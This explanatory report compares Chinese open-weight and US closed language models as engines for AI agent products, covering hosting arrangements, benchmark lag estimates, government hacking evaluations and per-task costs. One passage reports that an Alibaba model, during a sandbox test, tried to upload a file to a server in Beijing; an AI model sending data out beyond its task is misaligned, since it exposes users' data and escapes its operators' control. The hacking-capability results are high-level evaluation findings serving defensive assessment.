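# Chinese open-weight models and US frontier models in AI agent products: how they differ and how they are tested

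## The two groups of models and how they reach an agent product

An AI agent product is software in which a language model completes a task by taking a series of actions, such as editing code, browsing the web or sending email. Many companies that sell these products use another company's model instead of training their own. In 2026 they chose largely between closed models from US companies and open-weight models, which came mostly from Chinese companies. Customers can use a closed model only through an online service, while anyone can download, alter and run an open-weight model.

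A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine what text the model produces in reply to a given input. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and is a 1.56-terabyte download, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and the companies that run models usually charge by the million tokens. The host is the company or institution whose computers run the model. The scaffold is the software around the model that holds its instructions and memory, gives it tools and carries out its actions. One example is Grok Build, the scaffold for the US company SpaceXAI's coding agent. SpaceXAI published its code in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, so other developers can now study or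 reuse it.

When a user asks a coding agent to repair a failing test, the scaffold builds a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the host. The host runs the weights and returns tokens. If the tokens contain a tool request, such as one to open a file, the scaffold opens the file, adds its contents to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer. The host therefore receives whatever the agent reads, including files and emails that the user would not have pasted into a chat. The scaffold also limits what the model can do, so the same weights may be harmless in one product and risky in another.

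### What an open-weight release gives away

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes open-weight releases as those in which a developer makes a model's core parameters public. Open source generally also includes the training code and data sets, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI joins AWS ranks with new open-weight models*. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and none came with the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, published more than most. It released the K3 weights with a technical report and parts of its infrastructure, including tools for running agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Outsiders can thus run and test such a model as much as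 they like, but they usually cannot trace a behaviour back to the data that caused it.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot take the weights back once other people have copies. The developer of a closed model can still act after launch by filtering requests, watching for misuse, banning accounts or replacing the model. Whoever hosts a model controls these system-level safeguards, so an open-weight developer can apply them on its own service but not on anyone else's computers. Model-level safeguards, such as a trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, come with the downloaded weights, but anyone who has the weights can try to train them away. If someone later discovers a dangerous flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version, but people can keep using and sharing the old one.

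Some precautions therefore make sense only before release. Moonshot removed hacking data from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). After release, the developer can still set legal limits on use through the licence. Willison noted that K3's licence applies an extra condition to businesses that sell access to models. Once such a business and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. A large cloud company will probably comply, but the clause does little to stop a user who copies the files and ignores it.

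### The developers and their models

The main US developers are OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). There are more Chinese developers. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), which develops the GLM models, are primarily AI companies. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, develops Qwen, and the phone maker Xiaomi develops MiMo. Other large Chinese firms, including Tencent and the delivery company Meituan, also release model weights.

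The dates below are for the models that matter most to the comparison. The date for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from the discussion under *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Where a date is marked "by", it is the date of an early comparison with other models, and the model may have launched earlier.

| Date | Model | Developer | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | open |
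| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | closed |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | closed |
| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | open |
| by May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | closed |
| mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | open |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | closed |
| by July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | closed |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | open from 27 July |
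| by October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | closed |
| by October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | closed |
| 23 October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | open from early November |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | closed |

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more post-training, which is further training of a finished model to change its skills or behaviour. Its weights were not public for about the first twelve days. When Willison (2026) tried the model on launch day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, customers could use it only through Moonshot's service. Moonshot then published the weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share model files, and Huawei announced support for running them on its own chips, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

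Chinese models tend to be open and American models closed, but there are exceptions on both sides. On 1 December 2026 Amazon (2026) released Ergo, an open-weight model for software engineering and office work. Amazon compared it with other open-weight models, including two American ones, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Thinking Machines, a US start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, also chose open weights for its first model. GeekWire reported that OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, its first in more than five years. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of their strongest models.

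Alibaba has changed its policy on releasing the weights of its best Qwen models more than once. These models had been closed since late 2025, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. In August 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and promised to release the weights the following week, which Quartz (2026) called a first for the company at this scale. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* confirms that the weights were released. On 16 November Alibaba launched the successor, Qwen4-Max, but kept its weights closed, according to Stan (2026) in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. The company said that smaller versions of the series would soon be available, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Because only some versions can be downloaded, anyone who wants to independently test the model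 behind a "Qwen" product needs to know the exact version.

Other countries have their own models, most of them also open-weight. France has Mistral, whose Mistral Large 4 appears in Amazon's comparison. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and training code, which makes it fully open, as Mozilla points out. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the Indian company Sarvam released models with 30 and 105 billion parameters in March 2026. South Korea's government picked five domestic teams in August 2025 to build national models. The scale of these models is often very different. Kimi K3 has about 27 times as many parameters as Sarvam's larger model, which is far cheaper to run but probably a weaker choice for long agent tasks.

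### Four ways of "using a Chinese model"

A news report that a company uses a Chinese model can refer to any of four arrangements. They differ in who sees the data, who can add safeguards and who can withdraw the model.

The product maker may send its requests to the developer's own service in China. The developer then hosts the model and receives every prompt, along with any files the agent has read. Anthropic argued in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that companies under Chinese control face legal requirements that can compel them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate. Anthropic competes with these companies, and it wrote the statement to justify a sales ban and cited no particular case. But its point about control is reasonable, because a company under Chinese control could face such demands even if its server is in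 Singapore. The product maker can add checks only in its scaffold, while the developer can filter requests, ban accounts, and limit or end the service at any time. Three days after it unveiled K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported.

A host in another country can also run the unaltered weights. Amazon offers models from MiniMax, Moonshot and Qwen on Bedrock, its service for renting access to models, according to eWeek's *Amazon Bedrock Adds 18 Open-Weight Models*. Willison found that on the day Moonshot released K3's weights, seven providers were already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to different hosts. The customer's data go to the host, and to the marketplace if the customer uses one, but need not reach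 the Chinese developer. The host chooses the filters and monitoring. If it drops the model, the customer can move to another host or, with enough hardware, run a copy on its own premises.

Changing the host, however, does not change what the model learned in training, and an agent can send data out through its own actions. In October 2026 Cohere, a Canadian developer of rival models, said that an open Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), Stan reported. A single incident cannot show whether the model's training or the task caused this. Either way, a foreign host alone does not control who sees the data, so the product maker also has to control which addresses the agent can reach.

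Some companies train the open weights further on their own data and release the result as a derivative model under a new name. Data sent to the derivative go to whoever hosts it, often the company itself or a cloud provider it has hired. The company has more control over safeguards than it would with unaltered weights, because it can change the model's trained behaviour as well as the filters around it. Its training may strengthen refusals or unintentionally weaken them. The company can also withdraw the derivative from its own service, while the original developer has at most a claim under the licence.

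Users may not know where a derivative comes from. Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required products using the model or a derivative to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently if they had more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, as Willison recorded. Most products are much smaller than that, so their makers could leave the name out.

Finally, a customer may buy a complete agent product from a Chinese company. Moonshot sells Kimi Work and Kimi Code, and Alibaba offers Qwen4-Max in its apps QwenWork and Qoder. The seller controls the scaffold as well as the model and may see more than a host does, since the scaffold can handle passwords, browser sessions and files that never enter a prompt. The seller sets nearly all the safeguards, and the customer can do little more than refuse permissions or limit which accounts the agent can use. The seller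 can also withdraw the product or switch the model behind it. Open weights then give the customer little protection, because a copy of the model does not replace the rest of the product.

### US services in China

Companies that build agent products for users in China have less choice. OpenAI's list of countries and territories where it supports developer access to its models leaves out mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. Customers who use the service outside the listed places, or offer it to others there, risk losing their accounts. Google's list for its Gemini developer service also leaves out all three, though Google suggests that people outside the listed countries try Vertex AI, its cloud platform. Anthropic restricts access by ownership as well as location. Since September 2025 it has barred companies that are more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in unsupported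 regions such as China, even when they operate abroad.

OpenAI's restrictions helped its Chinese competitors early on. After it warned users in China in mid-2024 that it would cut them off, Baidu and Zhipu AI each offered them 50 million free tokens and Alibaba offered 22 million, according to *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*. The article also reports that customers could get around the ban through Microsoft, which continued to serve OpenAI's models to customers in Hong Kong through Azure and pointed those on the mainland to an equivalent service from its Chinese partner, 21Vianet.

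The barriers don't block all access. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that Chinese companies kept getting access to Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. In November 2026, TechNode carried a report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had tightened its employees' access to Claude and to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, even for those who paid for it themselves. But a company can hardly build a product for the Chinese public on access it could lose without notice. Agent products there run on domestic models, which also have to meet Chinese content rules. Foreign brands face the same pressure. Mercedes-Benz, for example, has put ByteDance's Doubao AI into its updated E-Class, together with a cockpit developed in China.

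## Benchmark tests of capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. To compare open-weight and closed models, testers often convert benchmark scores into a capability lag, the time between a frontier model reaching a score and another model reaching it. A frontier model is one of the most capable models publicly available at a given date. In 2026, testers reported lags of about two to about ten months for leading open-weight models. Most of this spread comes from differences in the tests they used, the models they compared and the dates they counted from.

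### How testers turn scores into months

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tests AI models for the US government. For its May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) adapted item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. The AI models take the place of the students, and the benchmark tasks take the place of the exam questions. Every model *i* has a capability θᵢ, every task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

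pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If a model's capability θ equals a task's difficulty δ, its chance of solving the task is one half, and the chance rises towards 1 as capability exceeds difficulty. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit a record of which models solved which tasks. Because the method estimates a separate difficulty for each task, it can put models on one scale even if some were not run on every test.

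The formula is easier to apply to odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in capability. CAISI reports capability on a scale where a 400-point difference multiplies the odds by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, a success rate of about 93 per cent. Both scores have a margin of error of 28 points, so the true ratio is plausibly between 11 and 18.

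The same difference is much harder to see on an easy test. If V4 Pro solves a task 95 per cent of the time, the formula predicts that GPT-5.5 will solve it 99.6 per cent of the time. If V4 Pro solves a task only 5 per cent of the time, the prediction for GPT-5.5 is 43 per cent. The same two models can therefore look equal on an older, easier benchmark and far apart on a newer, harder one.

To estimate how far V4 Pro lagged behind US models, CAISI looked for an earlier US model with about the same capability. The closest match was GPT-5, released about eight months before V4 Pro. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

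The main scores from that report are below, in per cent, with GLM-5.2's scores from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from a subset of the tasks.

| Test | Type of task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking puzzles | 71 | 46 | 32 | 39 |
| PortBench | rewriting a program in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 | 42 |
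| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing faults in real software | 81 | 79 | 74 | 75 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 | – |
| FrontierScience | advanced science problems | 79 | 72 | 74 | 75 |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 96 | 91 | 90 | 91 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | school mathematics competition | 100 | 92 | 97 | 99 |

On two more school mathematics tests, all four models scored between 94 and 99 per cent. V4 Pro's lag thus comes mostly from hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields, but hacking and abstract reasoning have only one test each. ARC-AGI-2, the abstract reasoning test, therefore counts as much as the three mathematics tests together. Weighting every test equally would probably have produced a shorter lag. However, CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, so it did not pick them to make V4 Pro look weak.

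### The estimates and why they differ

In its July assessment, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 overall and with Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking. The release dates imply a lag of about six months overall and four months in hacking. The overall lag is not strictly comparable with the eight-month lag for V4 Pro, because CAISI left ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had one of its weakest results, out of the July tests.

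The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, measured only hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from those suited to people with a technical background but little security experience to those suited to experts with ten years or more. AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to break into step by step. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and nearly seven on the ranges. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

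V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. But on the main range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking, so V4 Pro's lag there must have been longer than seven months. The headline estimate of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports an average lag since January 2026 instead of the lag of one model. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, launched the Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time. In December, Raschka (2026) used this scale in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* to calculate lags in days.

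| Tester | Date | Open-weight model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | nine tests in five fields | about 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | nine tests in four fields | about 6 months, from release dates |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| AISI | 2025, internal | models from January to September 2025 | hacking | 6 to 10 months |
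| Epoch AI | 2026 | the best since January 2026 | combined index | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 93 days |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Progress Index | 177 days |

Some of the disagreement over how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is only about which end date to use. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the score of Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model. Fable 5.1 was 52 days old when Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and 64 days old when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The first figure is the lag for customers willing to use Moonshot's own service, and the second is the lag for those who need the weights. A lag counted to the present keeps growing until a better open-weight model appears, and by 3 December it was 93 days.

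Similar lags in time can also correspond to very different gaps in skill. On the Progress Index, Ergo scored 323, Kimi K3.1 Pro 337 and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, 368. The 14 points between Ergo and Kimi correspond to 84 days of lag, while the 31 points between Kimi and Fable 5.2 correspond to 93 days. When frontier models improve rapidly over a short period, an open-weight model can be much weaker even if it is only a few months behind.

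The scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, 151.6 points on its index, with a likely range of 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 from April 2026 (158.2), so K2.6 could have been anywhere from level with the frontier to more than eight months behind it. An average over several models is more reliable but can hide large differences between them.

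The best American open-weight model on the Progress Index, Ergo, was nearly three months further behind than the best Chinese one. The lag of open-weight models is therefore not simply a lag of Chinese developers behind American ones.

### Public and held-out tests

Copies of a public benchmark's questions spread across the web. A developer may train a model on them, either deliberately or by failing to filter them out of the training data. The model then scores higher on the benchmark than it would on similar tasks it has not seen. To prevent this, some testers use held-out benchmarks, whose questions are not public.

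A forum study of 17 benchmarks found that the best open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind closed models on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. For each benchmark, the researchers set score thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measured how long after the first closed model the first open-weight model crossed each one. The recent results were almost the same when the researchers counted only Chinese open-weight models.

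Public and private tests can also differ in subject. All three of the study's reasoning benchmarks, where open-weight models were furthest behind, were private. Testing a closed model usually requires sending the questions to its developer's servers, so private tests can be exposed to developers of closed models. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath, one of the private mathematics tests. If closed models gained from such access, the private tests would overstate the lag.

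Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which ranks current models, changed in a similar direction on 27 October 2026. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60 per cent of the score in the new version. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. When Kimi K3.1 Pro launched, Willison noted that it scored 55 on the old version, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. On the new version, K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Opus 5.5 still scored 58. Moonshot had not yet published the K3.1 Pro weights. The best models available to download that day scored 32, which was 26 points behind Opus 5.5.

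Artificial Analysis also made the index harder, so private tests may not fully explain the nine points that Kimi lost. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists the earlier version's ten tests, including SciCode, a scientific programming test that the new version drops. The company also shortened CritPt, a set of research-level physics questions, by removing 30 that seven frontier models had solved on every attempt. Kimi was furthest behind on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard reasoning and knowledge questions, and on Terminal-Bench-Science, in which agents carry out scientific research tasks. Artificial Analysis does not describe either test as private, and together they account for about 7 of the 12 points between Kimi and Opus 5.5, based on the published weights. Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon also fell, from 53 to 50.

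### Training on tests, narrow skill or poor setup

The best evidence that developers trained on public tests comes from PortBench, a benchmark that CAISI built and keeps private. V4 Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified but 34 points behind on PortBench. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but when CAISI tested it on PortBench, it scored well below the older Opus 4.6. Training on SWE-Bench or very similar tasks would explain both results.

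A large drop from a public test to a private one is not enough to show that a Chinese developer trained on the public test, because CAISI found a similar pattern in some American models. GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, scored 73 per cent on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 41 per cent on the private PortBench, almost the same as V4 Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 was 6 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified but 17 points behind it on PortBench. Either American developers also trained on the public test, or PortBench is harder and measures somewhat different skills.

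Another explanation is that open-weight models have narrower skills. Their developers may have concentrated on tasks that benchmarks reward, such as mathematics and common programming jobs, even without using the test questions. Large closed developers probably also have more varied data and more feedback from business customers, as the forum study's researchers suspect. This explanation fits Kimi K3.1 Pro's results well. The model led all others on one test of command-line work, but scored little more than half as much as the leader on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific research in the same kind of environment. Training on leaked questions would not explain weaker results on tests that are not known to be private.

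Tests may also underestimate open-weight models. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent higher when CAISI used a prompt format that Z.ai recommended for mathematics. AISI thinks it probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune its setup for them. Some hosts also run open weights with small errors that lower a model's scores. In its July capability tests, CAISI disabled the American models' system-level safeguards, which gave them an advantage because fewer refusals counted against them.

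CAISI ran the V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 weights on its own cloud servers with the developers' recommended settings, and it reproduced each developer's published score on GPQA-Diamond. This makes a serious mistake in running the weights unlikely, but it does not show that CAISI's standard agent scaffold suited the Chinese models, since GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions. Still, a gain of 5 to 10 per cent from a better prompt is much too small to explain a difference of 34 points on PortBench, though it can reverse the order on a mathematics test where every model scores above 90.

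The Chinese models' extra lag on newer benchmarks is probably due mostly to their narrower skills, which become more apparent as tests get harder. Training on public tests may well add to the lag, but the scores alone cannot show by how much.

### Results on hacking

Government testers pay close attention to models' hacking ability because nobody can withdraw a dangerous capability once the weights are public. Open-weight models lag the best closed models by months, and AISI treats that lag as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the closed models can use it to fix weaknesses before similar capability becomes available without the same safeguards.

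In July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI tested the model together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the best American models. One of their tests, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks based on recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and gets partial credit for intermediate stages. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent.

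The difference was greatest at the final and most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. Kimi K3 often made some progress in exploiting a flaw, but it reached this stage on none of the 41 tasks. The leading American models reached it on an average of 20.

The institutes also ran K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The security company Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3, run on the tester's own machines, did well on bounded technical tasks, including some browser attacks, despite its failures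 on ExploitBench.

A newer result supersedes these figures. On 8 December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed frontier model from June 2026 on three new ranges with stronger defences. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level, even though Moonshot had removed hacking data from its training.

*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on a small company network called Doing Life in three of ten attempts, and Claude Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Ten attempts are too few to say which model is better. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both models used the same agent setup and that Mythos 5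 ran with its safeguards disabled. Its score should therefore reflect its skill more than its refusals.

Neither model broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models, also tested with their safeguards disabled, solved it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI concluded that the lag of four to seven months had broadly held, although the best open-weight models were now much more capable. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models with the hacking skills of today's best closed models to become available in 2027.

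All of these ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company. No human defenders respond to an intrusion, and The Last Ones does not penalize models for setting off alarms. The results are therefore better evidence of how the models rank than of what any of them could do to a real network.

### What the scores mean for agent products

An agent product needs a model that can work through many steps, and older results suggest that open-weight models were weaker at this than at answering questions. In late 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 89.3 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 89.8 for GPT-5. On Cybench, where the model has to use tools to solve hacking problems, it scored 40, compared with 73.5 for GPT-5. V4 Pro's results were similar in May 2026, when it was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond and 34 behind on PortBench.

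Long tasks can magnify small differences between models because errors accumulate. If a task has 32 steps and any error causes failure, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish it 72 per cent of the time, while one that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time will finish it only 38 per cent of the time. Agents can often notice and correct mistakes, so recovery matters as well. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Only the second weakness would matter much to a company building an email or office agent.

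Newer models fit the pattern less well. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents complete tasks in a command-line terminal. This was the highest score Artificial Analysis measured on the test for any model, open or closed. But Kimi scored 37 per cent on the question-answering test HLE-Diamond, against 68 for Claude Opus 5.5, and 34 per cent on Terminal-Bench-Science, against 63 for GPT-6 Astra. For this model, the subject and difficulty of a task seem to matter at least as much as whether the task involves tools.

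Coding results also depend on how the tester defines success. FrontierCode 2.0, a private test, has 132 tasks in real software projects and counts a solution only if a project's maintainer would accept it. Opus 5.5 scored 46 per cent. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 28 per cent, so Kimi K3.1 Pro scored no higher than that despite its lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0. K3.1 Pro may be as good as any closed model for running commands, but a company that wants code it can use without much review has reason to be more careful about choosing it.

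In Moonshot's own results, the earlier Kimi K3 came first on several tests of agent work. On Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, it scored 42 per cent on SWE-Marathon, a software engineering test, against 40 for Claude Opus 4.8, 39 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 35 for Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, scored 13. K3 was also slightly ahead of these closed models on BrowseComp, a web search test, but behind Fable 5 on JobBench and on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. Moonshot chose which results to publish, and V4 Pro's lag looked much longer on CAISI's tests than on DeepSeek's own. Even so, the large improvement over GLM-5.2 suggests that a product maker should not judge current open-weight models by tests of the previous generation.

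A product's settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Most of these comparisons use a model's highest effort setting, which lets it produce more reasoning before it answers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the Intelligence Index at maximum effort but only 35 at low effort, below Kimi K3.1 Pro's 46. A company that runs Opus 5.5 at low effort to save money may be selling a less capable agent than a competitor that uses the Chinese model.

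## Price lists and measured cost per task

Hosts usually charge for a model by the token, but the buyer of an agent product is paying for finished work. Price per token is the figure on a host's price list. Cost per attempted task is the charge for all the tokens a model reads and writes while it tries a task, whether or not it succeeds. Cost per solved task also takes in the failed attempts. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a customer who retries until the task is done pays on average

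cost per solved task = c / p.

A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $2 per solved task. One that costs 60 cents per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time costs $2.40 per solved task, so it is more expensive to use despite its lower cost per attempt. This calculation assumes that someone notices every failure and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. But a model that fails a hard task will often fail it again, which raises the cost.

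### Why agents depend on the price of cached input

An agent's scaffold resends the growing history at every step, so most of what the host receives is text it has already processed. The host can store the results of that processing and reuse them when the next prompt begins with the same text. This is called caching, and hosts charge much less for cached input than for new input.

If each step adds k tokens to the history, the model reads k + 2k + … + nk = k·n(n + 1)/2 tokens over n steps, of which only nk are new. The cached share of the input is then (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 90 per cent after 19 steps and 99 per cent after 199.

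The lower half of the table below shows what a job with a million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens would cost at the May 2026 prices in CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input, per million tokens | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Cached input, per million tokens | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output, per million tokens | $3.48 | $4.50 |
| Job with nothing cached | $1.91 | $0.98 |
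| Job with 90% of input cached | $0.36 | $0.37 |
| Job with 99% of input cached | $0.21 | $0.31 |

With nothing cached, V4 Pro costs about twice as much as the American model. With 90 per cent of the input cached, the two cost about the same, and at 99 per cent V4 Pro is a third cheaper. A company that compares only the prices for new input and output could therefore pick the more expensive model for a long agent task. The saving shrinks if the scaffold changes something near the start of the prompt at each step, such as the current time, because the host then has to process everything after that point again at the full price.

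DeepSeek has since made cached input even cheaper. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, Franzen (2026) calculated the cost of an agent rereading the same 500,000 tokens in each of 100 requests. The cached reads cost $25 on Claude Opus 5, $20 on GPT-5.6 Sol, $15 on Kimi K3 and about $0.15 on V4.1 Flash. These figures leave out new input and output, so they overstate the difference in the total bill.

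DeepSeek's price in this example is also its off-peak rate. DeepSeek charges double on weekdays from 01:00 to 04:00 and from 06:00 to 10:00 UTC, which are office hours in Beijing. American customers pay the lower rate for nearly all of their working day.

### What the government testers measured

In September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. Across 13 benchmarks, one US model cost an average of 35 per cent less than DeepSeek V3.1, then DeepSeek's best model, for similar performance. CAISI's announcement of the findings quoted the US commerce secretary as saying that American AI "dominates".

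Seven months later the same agency, CAISI, found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. The results ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. For a fair comparison, CAISI had excluded US models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini.

CAISI calculated these costs from the developers' list prices, although it ran V4 Pro on rented chips, and it counted only the tasks that both models solved. Leaving out the money spent on failures makes the model that fails more often look less expensive. The effect was probably small, because the two models had nearly equal success rates on most of the tests. Only two of the seven benchmarks, on hacking and software repair, used an agent, which is a bigger limitation for judging agent products. The others were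 science and mathematics questions, where caching saves little.

In July, AISI measured costs on much longer tasks. An attempt on one of its simulated company networks could use 100 million tokens. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt of that length cost about $85 on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on V4 Pro. AISI also compared pairs of models on tasks that both solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4 Pro.

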